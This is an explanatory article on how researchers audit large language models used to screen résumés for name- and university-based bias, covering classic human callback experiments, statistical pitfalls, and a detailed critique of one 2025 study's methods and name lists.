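# How Names and University Prestige Change the Scores Language Models Give to Résumés

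## How changing one detail on a résumé measures bias

Employers use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to score, rank, accept or reject job applicants. A model used this way, called a screening model, evaluates a résumé against a job description. It often does this before any person looks at the applications, so a systematic bias against some applicants could affect many people without anyone noticing.

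Researchers look for bias with a paired audit, in which they submit the same application twice with one detail changed and compare the results. The detail is usually the applicant's name, which has no bearing on ability but suggests race and sex, traits that US law forbids employers to consider. Other audits change the university. Their results are harder to judge because a degree can be evidence of skill, while institution prestige (the university's public standing) may or may not be.

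### Four ways to screen with a language model

An employer can ask a language model for a match score, a rating, say from 1 to 10, of how well a résumé fits a job. An audit of these scores measures the score gap, which is the average difference in match score between the two versions of the same résumé.

An employer can also ask the model for a decision. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a job posting and one candidate's profile, and asked it to answer yes or no on whether the candidate should advance to a phone interview, using a single word. They measured the callback gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of applications advanced, in percentage points. Yes-or-no answers are a coarse measure because a name could considerably lower the probability the model assigns to "yes" without changing its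 answer.

In a pairwise choice, the model receives two candidates together and picks one. Small differences matter more than in scoring, because a preference too slight to change a rounded score can still decide between two otherwise equal candidates. The format also introduces position bias, a tendency to prefer a candidate because of where the résumé appears in the prompt, so careful researchers run every pair in both orders.

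Software can rank résumés by text similarity without giving a verdict on any of them. It turns each résumé and the job description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and puts the résumés whose embeddings are closest to the job description's at the top.

Whether an audit finds bias can depend on the task it gives the model. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions, which differed in name, pronouns and some descriptive wording but not in work history, education or skills. Every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average. When the researchers asked the same models to recommend jobs, they found only a slight tendency to suggest managerial titles more often for men.

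### Where the method comes from

Economists used paired audits to study hiring discrimination before language models existed. Wage surveys could not settle whether American employers treat Black and White applicants differently, because employers see things about workers that surveys leave out. Some researchers therefore sent matched pairs of actors to real interviews. Critics replied that no two people match in everything an employer might care about, and that actors who know a study's purpose can influence the result, even unintentionally. Written applications avoid both problems because researchers can change one detail on a résumé while keeping the rest the same, and no actor has to meet the employer.

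For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. The jobs were in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They sent four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker, to most advertisements. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They counted the calls and e-mails that offered an interview.

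Of the 4,870 résumés, those with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time and those with Black names 6.45 percent, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. An applicant with a White name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about 15. The economists estimated that a White name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience would.

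A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for White names from 8.50 to 10.79 percent, but for Black names only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Most employers showed no difference in treatment, since 83 percent of the advertisements led to no callback at all. About 8.4 percent favoured the White names and 3.5 percent the Black names. The evidence of discrimination is the imbalance between those last two figures, which no single advertisement could show.

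Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that their study measured callbacks rather than jobs or wages, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that newspaper advertisements are only one way to find work.

Kline, Rose and Walters later ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They aimed to cover 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and to send four pairs of applications to each job, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with White names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names.

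This effect is proportionally far smaller than the earlier one, 9 percent instead of 50. Much of the difference comes from the higher overall contact rate. Employers contacted about 24 percent of these applicants, nearly three times the rate in the 2004 study, so a similar gap in percentage points produces a smaller ratio. Comparing audits, of people or of models, therefore requires checking whether a headline number is a gap in percentage points or a ratio.

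The gaps also vary widely between companies. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps account for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, but some firms clearly favoured men and others women.

### 2.1 points or 1.6?

Later papers report different results for this experiment. Keita and colleagues cite a racial gap of 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues cite 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap within employers after a statistical adjustment for each combination of employer and occupation.

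The 2.1 is the article's own headline. It is the average difference in contact rates over all 83,643 applications, from a regression that allows for region, the wave of the experiment and the other details on the résumé. (The unrounded estimate is 2.05, which is why the raw difference sometimes appears as 2.0.)

The main text of the article contains no 1.6-point gap of the kind Gao and colleagues describe, but it has other numbers near 1.6. One is the racial gap for a baseline applicant, who is a man under 40 with no club, pronouns or associate degree on his résumé. Another is a standard deviation, which measures how much the gap varies from firm to firm. The appendix gives an average of 1.64 points across firms, from an alternative statistical model that lets some firms favour Black applicants.

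The adjustment is also unlikely to produce 1.6. Nearly every job received as many Black names as White ones, so employer and occupation are already balanced between the two groups, and adjusting for them should hardly change the average gap. When Kline and colleagues do separate the effects of firm and job title, the average gap in that sample is 1.96 points. A language model's callback gap should therefore be compared with 2.1. A model with a gap of 2.1 points would match that human benchmark but exceed a benchmark of 1.6 by about a third.

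Neither human experiment sent the same résumé twice to one employer, since a recruiter might well have spotted the copy. In the larger experiment, the two applicants in a pair had different past employers, and only the random assignment of names made the groups comparable on average. When a language model handles each request separately, earlier résumés don't affect its score, so a researcher can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name, which gives a cleaner comparison within each pair than any human audit could.

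### What a name signals

These experiments varied names, not race itself. A name is a proxy, meaning a detail that reveals or correlates with a protected trait but is not itself one, and it also correlates with other things.

Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for first names that were much more frequent in one racial group than in the other among babies born in Massachusetts from 1974 to 1979. They then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each name. People associated most of the names with the intended race, but many did not think of Maurice and Jerome as Black names, so the economists dropped both, even though they are distinctively Black in the birth records. Kline and colleagues relied on frequency, and their list includes Maurice.

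The most familiar complication is that names can also signal social class. Parents' income and education differ from name to name even within one racial group, and Kline and colleagues cite S. Michael Gaddis's 2017 study of how people perceive the names in such audits, among others, on this point. An employer who passes over Lakisha may be reacting to a guess about her family's income. Both experiments found some evidence that this is not the main explanation. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured background by the education of mothers who chose each name and found that it had little relation to callbacks. Kline and colleagues compared first names within each group of the same race and sex and detected no difference in how well the names did.

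That evidence is about human recruiters, so whether it applies to language models has to be tested separately. A model learns from a large amount of text in which names appear alongside occupations, places and life stories, and it may respond to associations that a busy recruiter would miss.

A name can suggest nationality as well as race. Keita and colleagues report that Crabtree and colleagues (2023) found that names signal citizenship, education and income. Such signals are easy to include by accident. In the larger experiment, the Black surname list includes Pierre, Jean and Francois, which may suggest a Haitian family, and the White list includes Yoder and Stoltzfus, which may suggest an Amish one.

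Names can also suggest age. Both human experiments took first names from people born in the later 1970s. Gao and colleagues reused those lists for entry-level jobs in 2026, when a typical Latoya or Jennifer from that generation was about 50. Because the Black and White names come from the same years, the effect of age should largely cancel out in comparisons between the groups, but it could still make all the applicants look slightly odd.

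A name's rarity can also affect the result. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and a common name is often a single token, while a rare one is split into several. Keita and colleagues list the number of tokens among the factors that can change a result but have no connection to identity.

A model may also miss the signal that a detail is meant to send. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind full profiles that contained a name, affiliations and sometimes a language. The models identified the intended group at least 98.5 percent of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8 percent for White versions, mostly because they answered that the group could not be determined. A résumé meant to signal a White applicant may therefore signal no particular group in practice.

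All this is why a study needs many names per group. With one Black and one White name, the difference between the groups is also the difference between two particular names, and no number of résumés will separate them. Suppose that individual names push a match score up or down with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.3$ points, for reasons unrelated to race. With $k$ names in each group, the error this adds to the score gap has a standard deviation of

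$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2/k}.$$

With one name per group, that is 0.42 points, which is larger than many gaps a researcher might want to detect. With 19 first names per group, the number Kline and colleagues used, it is about 0.10. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for every racial or ethnic group.

Using more names does not remove an association that the whole group shares. If nearly all the Black names on a list also suggest a poorer family than the White names do, averaging the scores across names leaves that difference in place. The researcher has to choose names that suggest the same class, or measure the association and adjust for it.

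### The same score gap and different shortlists

When well-chosen names produce a score gap, its effect on applicants depends on the employer's cutoff score. Suppose a model scores ten résumés on a scale of 1 to 10, once under name A and once under name B.

| Résumé | Score under name A | Score under name B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 |
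| 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 |
| **Average** | **6.6** | **6.2** |

The score gap is 0.4 points in favour of name A. If the employer interviews everyone who scores 8 or more, résumés 1 to 3 get through under either name, and the gap changes nobody's outcome. The same is true with a cut-off of 6, where seven get through either way. With a cut-off of 7, seven of the ten get an interview under name A and only three under name B. Four people lose their chance, and the callback gap is 40 percentage points. (The impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 3/7, or 0.43.)

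So a small average gap does not prove that the consequences are small, particularly when many applicants score close to the cut-off. Even an average gap of zero does not prove it. If name B raised the scores of résumés 1, 2, 3 and 8 by one point each and lowered those of résumés 4 to 7 as before, both names would average 6.6. With a cut-off of 7, the same four people would still miss out, because the extra points would go to three candidates who had already passed and one who would remain below the cut-off.

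Many employers have a fixed number of interview slots instead of a fixed cut-off score. The score needed for an interview then depends on who else applied, and losing a point matters only if another candidate moves ahead as a result. An audit that reports only the score gap can't show how many people a name would affect. To work that out, a researcher needs the scores of individual résumés and a realistic rule for choosing the shortlist.

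### Random variation between runs

The scores in the table might change if someone ran the model again, but both calculations assume they wouldn't. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At ordinary settings, the same résumé can score 7 on one run and 6 on the next.

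Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, and treat the answers as deterministic. This setting reduces variation but may not remove it. Keita and colleagues, citing Song and colleagues (2025), note that identical requests can return different outputs. Tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change the answer when "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely. Employers may also use a different temperature, so an audit at zero can miss variation that real applicants face.

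Before changing any name, a researcher needs to submit the unchanged application several times and record how much the result varies. Without that baseline, random variation can be mistaken for bias. Suppose 60 of 1,000 applicants get a different decision when the researcher changes the name. If 50 of those decisions would also have changed on a rerun with the original name, most of the apparent effect is chance.

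Direction helps to tell the two apart, because noise should help each name about equally often. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only name A gets through and $c$ the number in which only name B does. Pairs with the same outcome under both names say nothing about the gap and drop out. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, then computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and treats a value above 3.84 as unlikely to be chance, at the usual 5 percent level. In the invented example with a cut-off of 7, $b = 4$ and $c = 0$, which gives 2.25. Four changes all in one direction look damning, but four coin tosses come out all heads or all tails one time in eight. Ten résumés are simply too few, which is part of the reason Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs for each model.

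The baseline is necessary even with a large sample. Over thousands of pairs, random changes in the two directions nearly cancel, so the callback gap is about right. But every random change, in either direction, adds to the count of individual applicants whose result changed.

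## Names and colleges swapped in 400 job and résumé pairs

In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) changed both the name and the college on real résumés and asked twelve language models to score how well each résumé matched a job. They concluded that gender and race no longer had much effect on newer models' scores, but that the applicant's college still did. Both findings depend on a statistical method that turns small effects into exact zeros, and on seriously flawed lists of names and colleges.

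The twelve models came out in 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the scores are out of date. The experiment is still worth studying because it varies both names and colleges, and because the published coefficients are detailed enough to check the conclusions against.

### Where the 384,000 scores come from

The researchers work at Megagon Labs, which has built matching software with data from the job site Indeed. They started with pairs of real job descriptions and résumés, each pair labeled as matched or unmatched. For each of 40 occupations, they randomly drew five matched and five unmatched pairs, for a total of 400. They then made 80 versions of each pair by changing the name and the college, and had each of the twelve models score all 32,000 versions, which produced 384,000 scores.

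Iso and colleagues name *Machamp* (Wang, Li and Hirota, 2021) as their source. *Machamp* is a benchmark for deciding whether two database records belong together, and its seven public tasks cover restaurants, books, films, watches, computers and academic papers, but not résumés. Iso and colleagues call their data proprietary, and their description better fits *Machop* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same laboratory. *Machop* used 2,000 pairs of jobs and résumés from Indeed's American site, 600 of which experts had labelled as matches. In one example, a nurse practitioner has the right degree, the right certificates and more than three years of experience, but the pair is labelled "no match" because the job is in neonatal intensive care, where the nurse has never worked.

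If the 400 pairs come from that collection, a match means that an expert considered the candidate qualified on paper, not that an employer hired the person or that the person did the job well.

The prompt instructed the model to consider educational background, work experience and technical skills, and to reply with only a rating from 1 to 10. It defined the scale in bands. For example, 4 or 5 meant a fair match with notable gaps, and 8 or 9 meant a very good match with very few gaps.

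The researchers took the names from Faker, a free program that invents realistic personal details for software testing. They used five male and five female names from each of eight settings: the United States, Britain, Spain, Mexico, Japan, China, Zulu-speaking South Africa and Twi-speaking Ghana. The first two settings represent White applicants, the next two Hispanic, the next two Asian and the last two Black. The researchers also used 16 colleges, in four groups of four.

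| Group | Colleges |
|---|---|
| Ivy League | Harvard, Yale, Princeton, Columbia |
| Historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) | Howard, Spelman, Morehouse, North Carolina A&T |
| Women's colleges | Wellesley, Smith, Bryn Mawr, Mount Holyoke |
| Lesser-known colleges | Central Arkansas, Western Carolina, Eastern Michigan, Southern Illinois |

### Measuring accuracy with ROC AUC

Iso and colleagues first checked whether the scores separate matched from unmatched pairs, because a model that gave every applicant a 5 would treat all names equally but be useless to an employer. They measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC).

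For every possible cut-off score, the curve plots the share of matched résumés correctly let through against the share of unmatched ones wrongly let through. The area under the curve can range from 0 to 1.

That area has a simpler meaning. Pick one matched and one unmatched résumé at random, with scores $S_m$ and $S_u$. The AUC is the probability that the matched one scores higher, with a tie counting as half:

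$$\text{AUC} = P(S_m > S_u) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_m = S_u).$$

Suppose three matched résumés score 9, 7 and 6 and three unmatched ones score 7, 4 and 3. Of the nine possible pairs of a matched and an unmatched résumé, the matched one scores higher in seven, ties in one (7 and 7) and scores lower in one (6 and 7). Counting the tie as half gives 7.5 out of 9, or an AUC of 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and an AUC of 1 would mean that every matched résumé scored higher than every unmatched one.

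GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the three OpenAI models in the experiment, reached about 0.80. Other developers' models from the same period, Meta's LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, Mistral v0.1 and Yi-34B, stayed around 0.50, little better than chance. The later LLaMA-3, LLaMA-3.1 and Yi-1.5 reached about 0.90, level with GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. Mistral v0.2 reached about 0.80, but the newer v0.3 did worse.

A model with an AUC of 0.9 can still be considerably biased, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a model might give every matched résumé a 9 and every unmatched one a 3, then subtract a point if the applicant has name B. Every matched résumé would still score higher than every unmatched one, so the AUC would be a perfect 1, but with a cut-off of 9, no applicant with name B would get an interview.

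Telling qualified applicants from unqualified ones is also easier than ranking applicants who are all reasonable candidates. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, a study of 736 résumés submitted to real openings, compared ratings by GPT-4 with ratings by humans and found only a weak correlation. (It also found that GPT-4's scores differed no more between racial and gender groups than the human ratings did.) The human ratings may have been the unreliable ones, but a high AUC on clearly labelled pairs is still poor evidence that a model would agree with a recruiter about a real shortlist.

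### What an L1 penalty does to small effects

Iso and colleagues measured the effect of names and colleges using linear regression with an L1 penalty. Linear regression treats each score as a baseline plus a fixed number of points, called a coefficient, for each attribute of the applicant. The baseline applicant here is a White man from an Ivy League college. A coefficient of −0.3 for Black names would mean that having a Black name lowers the score by 0.3 points when the other attributes stay the same.

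Plain regression chooses the coefficients that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. It almost never returns an exact zero, because chance alone produces some tiny difference between any two groups. The L1 penalty adds a cost for every coefficient in proportion to its size. In a common form, the method looks for the coefficients that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|.$$

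Here $y_i$ is the score of version $i$, $\beta_0$ is the baseline, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if version $i$ has attribute $j$ and 0 otherwise. The first part measures the prediction error. The second is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A coefficient stays in the model only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

The case of a single attribute makes the consequence clear. Let half the versions have women's names and half men's, and let $d$ be the ordinary score gap between them. The coefficient that minimises the expression is then

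$$\beta = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |d| \le 4\lambda,\\ d - 4\lambda & \text{if } d > 4\lambda,\\ d + 4\lambda & \text{if } d < -4\lambda. \end{cases}$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, every gap up to 0.2 points becomes exactly zero, and a gap of 0.3 shrinks to 0.1. A zero therefore means only that any gap did not exceed a threshold, and the model may still have treated the two groups differently. The threshold depends on $\lambda$, and Iso and colleagues do not report the value they used or how they chose it. Their zeros could rule out gaps above 0.01 points or only gaps above half a point.

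The researchers count an attribute as influential in an occupation if its coefficient survives the penalty. In the caption to their main figure, they call the surviving effects statistically significant, but surviving the penalty doesn't establish that. A significance test measures how often chance would produce a gap this large. A coefficient survives the penalty if it improves the model's fit enough to outweigh the penalty, and if $\lambda$ is small, many chance differences will do so.

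The count also favors attributes with more coefficients. Gender has one, for women, while race has three (Asian, Black and Hispanic), as does college. If an occupation counts as affected when any of an attribute's coefficients survives, and each survives by chance in 10 percent of occupations, gender would appear to matter in 10 percent of occupations, and race and college in about 27 percent each. This could explain some of the difference between the gender and college results.

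*JobFair*, a 2024 benchmark of gender bias in hiring, did find gender effects in models of the same period. It used an actual significance test, a permutation test that shuffles the gender labels many times to see how large a gap arises by chance. Seven of its ten models showed a significant bias against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. Its résumés and selection of models differ from those of Iso and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. But the *JobFair* results are a good reason not to read a row of zeros as proof of equal treatment.

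### Results by model family

LLaMA-1's scores changed with gender in about 60 percent of the 40 occupations and with race in about 80 percent. Iso and colleagues found no clear sign of either effect in the GPT models, and later LLaMA models came close to that result. Yi-1.5 showed less of an effect than its predecessor, while all three Mistral versions showed some effect of both gender and race.

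College effects were more common than gender or race effects. They became rarer over time in most model families. The exception was LLaMA, where they rose from about 20 percent of occupations (8) in LLaMA-3 to about 40 percent (16) in LLaMA-3.1.

These shares count occupations with an effect of any size. The researchers also published coefficients, averaged over groups of occupations. They grouped occupations by whether men or women dominate them for the comparisons of gender and women's colleges, and by how strongly White workers are represented for the comparisons of race and HBCUs. The table gives the largest average coefficient for each model, in points on the 1-to-10 scale. A positive number means the model favoured women over men, a minority group over White applicants, or an HBCU or women's college over the Ivy League.

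| Model | AUC, roughly | Gender | Race | HBCU or women's college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.5 | +0.121 | +0.307 | +0.463 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.5 | +0.031 | +0.025 | +0.138 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.017 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.034 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 0.5 | +0.050 | +0.146 | +0.294 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 0.8 | −0.047 | −0.056 | −0.191 |
| Mistral v0.3 | below v0.2 | +0.023 | +0.086 | +0.187 |
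| Yi-34B | 0.5 | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.279 |
| Yi-1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.009 | −0.032 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.8 | 0 | −0.010 | −0.018 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.008 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | +0.010 |

The models with large coefficients are mostly the ones that could not do the task. LLaMA-1 had an AUC of about 0.5, so its scores were almost useless for telling whether a candidate was qualified. Meta released it without post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers and what it refuses, and it was poorly suited to a prompt that requires a number and nothing else. Its reactions to names are weak evidence about any screening model an employer would have chosen. The drop in coefficients from LLaMA-1 to LLaMA-3 combines better performance on the task with weaker reactions to names, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

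Iso and colleagues suggest that Mistral's architecture or training data may explain the persistent effects in its models. Size is at least as plausible an explanation, because the Mistral models have 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, while the LLaMA and Yi models have between 34 and 70 billion.

Their text also does not match their numbers in two places. They write that LLaMA-1 favours women in female-dominated occupations, but the coefficient there is 0.004, against 0.121 in occupations with a balanced workforce. They also write that Yi-1.5 favours women in female-dominated occupations and disadvantages other groups, but every gender coefficient for Yi-1.5 is zero. The description fits the older Yi-34B, which has a small positive coefficient in female-dominated occupations and small negative ones elsewhere, so they may have swapped the two models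 in the text.

### Forty percent of occupations and 0.03 points

LLaMA-3.1's scores change with the college in 40 percent of occupations, twice as many as for its predecessor, but the average effects are small. The largest average effect among the coefficients is 0.034 points out of 10, a penalty for women's colleges in occupations with a balanced workforce. If the scores are whole numbers, one résumé in 29 losing a single point would produce that average. The averages for HBCUs are zero or slightly positive, so on this evidence LLaMA-3.1 doesn't consistently score Ivy League résumés higher.

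The newer LLaMA, Yi and GPT models all have average coefficients within 0.04 of zero. Among the last versions of each family, only Mistral v0.3 falls outside that range.

The two figures can both be right, partly because opposite effects cancel out in an average. If a model adds 0.3 points for an HBCU in two of ten occupations, subtracts 0.3 in two others and shows no effect in the other six, it reacts to colleges in 40 percent of occupations, but its average coefficient is zero. A Howard graduate applying for an accounting job could still lose points, and higher scores for Howard graduates in nursing would not make up for that loss.

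The penalty also shrinks every coefficient it doesn't set to zero, so the real gaps are probably larger than the published ones. The averages include occupations where the coefficient is zero, so the effect within the affected occupations must be larger than the averages.

The most important reason may be that the published coefficients compare HBCUs and women's colleges with the Ivy League but leave out the lesser-known colleges. Howard and Harvard differ in the race of their typical student as well as in ranking. Wellesley and Smith are famous and selective, so a small gap between them and Harvard is weak evidence of how a model treats graduates of an obscure college. Comparing Eastern Michigan with Harvard would test prestige much more directly. Large effects for the lesser-known group could account for much of the 40 percent, but the published coefficients don't show whether those effects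 exist. Answering that requires later experiments on prestige, with other models and designs.

### Names under the wrong label

A more basic problem with the gender results is that many of the names do not fit their label. The list of Mexican men includes Lucía Briseño Trejo and Blanca Toledo, and the list of Mexican women includes Rodrigo Irizarry Concepción and Dr. Renato Maestas. Of the ten Mexican names, five clearly belong to the other sex and two combine a man's and a woman's first name, such as David Linda. The Ghanaian lists are worse, with seven of ten names mislabeled, including Joanna and Constance as men and Benjamin and Kwaku as women. The Zulu and Chinese lists also contain errors, such as listing Sandile, usually a man's name, as a woman's and Yumei, usually a woman's name, as a man's.

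Faker is the likely cause. In Faker's *Language es_MX*, a documentation page on Mexican names from about 2019, the command for a man's name returned Miriam Sergio Guillen, and the command for a woman's returned Serafín Marco Antonio Limón Cervántez. The examples in the current page, Faker's *Locale es_MX*, have the right gender, but the general name command returns men's and women's names mixed together, some with titles. The old page for Ghana, Faker's *Language tw_GH*, has correct examples for the gendered commands but also includes a fictional profile of a man called Eunice Adoma. Using an outdated version of Faker, or the general command instead of the gendered ones, could have produced lists like these. Iso and colleagues don't say which version or commands they used.

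Wrong labels hide real effects. Across all 80 names, roughly a quarter are on the wrong list. If a quarter of the "men" are women and a quarter of the "women" are men, the measured gap is only half the true one, because

$$d_{\text{measured}} = (1 - 0.25 - 0.25)\,d_{\text{true}} = 0.5\,d_{\text{true}}.$$

The penalty then increases the error. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.2 points, the method would detect a true gap of 0.3 points if the labels were correct. With these labels, the measured gap would be 0.15 points, and the method would report zero.

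The Ghanaian lists contain enough errors to reverse the result. Three of the five names listed as men's are women's names, and four of the five listed as women's are men's. A model that gave women half a point more would appear to give them 0.2 points less. So the row of zeros for gender in the newer models is weak evidence of equal treatment, and the small positive and negative coefficients in the older models are hard to interpret.

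Some names also include titles. Three of the 20 names that represent Black applicants begin with "Dr.", as does one of the 20 Hispanic names, but none of the White or Asian names do. Because a doctorate is a qualification, the title itself could raise a score. If it added half a point, the average for Black names would rise by 0.075 points, about twice the largest coefficient of any kind in the newer LLaMA, Yi and GPT models. That could cancel a real penalty against Black names. One of the Mexican names begins with "Sr(a).", the Spanish equivalent of "Mr/Ms" on a form, which no real applicant would put on a résumé.

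The race labels are imprecise even where the names are correct. Bertrand and Mullainathan used names that were common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha. Iso and colleagues used Zulu and Ghanaian names, such as Mcebisi Miya and Kwasi Karikari-Baawia, which suggest an immigrant from Africa. A model could penalise applicants with the first kind of name but not the second, or the reverse. The Hispanic group mixes Spaniards with Mexicans, and the Asian group contains no Indian, Korean, Vietnamese or Filipino names. The White group is half British, and its American half includes Kenneth Silva, whose surname is common in Latin America. The race coefficients therefore measure some blend of race, nationality and language.

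*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a hiring software vendor's comparison of its own scoring model with several language models, uses real applicants instead of invented names. The applicants declared their own gender and race, so the study doesn't have to infer them from names. But it has no matched pairs of résumés, so a difference in scores may reflect real differences in experience and skills.

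### How the colleges reached the résumés

Some of the listed colleges also signal traits that the names are supposed to signal. Spelman is both an HBCU and a women's college, though Iso and colleagues count it only as an HBCU. Morehouse, also in the HBCU group, is a men's college. If the researchers combined names and colleges freely, some versions describe a Roger King who graduated from Wellesley or a Krystal Dean who graduated from Morehouse. A model might score such a résumé low because of the contradiction, and the low score would be counted in the regression as an effect of the college.

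Degrees can clash with colleges too. A nurse practitioner like the one in the *Machop* example has a master's degree in nursing. Princeton has no nursing school, so changing the university to Princeton gives the applicant an impossible degree. A model might well lower the applicant's score for that reason, which would look like a penalty for prestige. Doubting an impossible degree is fair, even though employers and researchers can disagree about whether prestige is a fair criterion.

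The prompt adds to the difficulty because it lists educational background, but not names, among the things to consider. A model that gives a Harvard graduate a higher score may only be following that instruction. Iso and colleagues call the college effects implicit bias, but to show that the models favor some colleges without being told to consider educational background, they would need a second prompt that leaves education out or limits it to the degree and subject.

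Each pair had 80 versions, and eight settings, two genders and five names already make 80 combinations. To combine every name with every college group, the researchers would have needed 320 versions of each pair, or 1,280 to combine every name with all 16 colleges. Each name therefore seems to have appeared with only one college per pair, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched names to colleges.

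If each name always went with the same college, the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. The Ivy League résumés would always carry the same 20 or so names, and any effect peculiar to those names would be counted as an effect of the Ivy League. Assigning colleges at random would avoid this but would make the comparison between colleges less balanced. Every name appears once with every job and résumé pair, so men and women, or Black and White applicants, have exactly the same mix of matched and unmatched résumés. With random assignment, one group of colleges would get a few more matched résumés by chance, which would raise its average score.

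That luck can be larger than the effects in question. Suppose a model gives matched pairs an 8 and unmatched pairs a 3. Each occupation has 800 scores, or about 200 per college group. The scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, so the chance difference between two college groups has a standard deviation of

$$2.5\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{200}+\tfrac{1}{200}} = 0.25 \text{ points}.$$

A regression can remove this by including a separate baseline for each of the ten pairs in an occupation, so that it compares versions of the same résumé only with each other. Iso and colleagues describe attributes for gender, race and college but mention no such baselines. Without them, even if a model ignored names and colleges, chance would produce college effects in some occupations and no name effects, a pattern much like their main finding for the newer models. They also report no repeated runs of unchanged résumés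 to measure the noise.

Finally, each group has only four colleges. If individual colleges shift scores with a standard deviation of just 0.1 points, the earlier formula for names, with $k = 4$, gives an error of 0.07 points, twice the largest average college effect in LLaMA-3.1.

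## Ranking résumés by text similarity

Some software ranks résumés by how close their embeddings are to the embedding of the job description. Each embedding is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. Developers train the embedding model on pairs of texts, such as questions and their answers, so that texts that belong together have vectors that point in similar directions.

Ranking résumés by text similarity takes little enough computation to use for a first pass through thousands of applications. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026), for example, compares embedding models in a candidate search system for job orders in France, using recruiters' judgments of which candidates were relevant.

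The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a résumé vector $v_r$ and a job vector $v_d$, it is

$$\text{sim}(r,d)=\frac{v_r\cdot v_d}{\|v_r\|\,\|v_d\|}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths makes the similarity depend only on their directions. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

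Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each.

| Text | Vector | Similarity to the job |
|---|---|---|
| Job description | (3, 4) | |
| Résumé 1 with name A | (4.0, 3.0) | 0.960 |
| Résumé 2 | (1.8, 5.0) | 0.956 |
| Résumé 1 with name B | (4.1, 2.9) | 0.952 |

For résumé 1 with name A, the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.960. The calculation doesn't separate the name from the text relevant to the job, so changing the name moves the vector a little. The similarity then falls by 0.008, and résumé 1 drops from first place to second.

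### What the 85 percent counts

The best-known audit of this method is *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, by Wilson and Caliskan (2024). They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public datasets, covering nine occupations. They ranked the résumés with three open models, E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. All three derive from Mistral-7B, and SFR is a further-trained version of E5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated models would be.

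The researchers put a first name at the top of each résumé, followed by the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American. The main set had 80 first names, 20 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The researchers used another 40 White names to check the effect of name frequency. Courtney is on two lists, so the 120 entries include 119 different names. Comparing every résumé with every job description in its occupation gives 39,814 combinations, and repeating each comparison with 80 names gives more than three million similarities per model.

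Résumés without names scored on average 0.0437 higher for jobs in their own occupation than for jobs in other occupations, so the ranking works to some extent. But this advantage is small enough that the invented shift of 0.008 in the table would be nearly a fifth of it.

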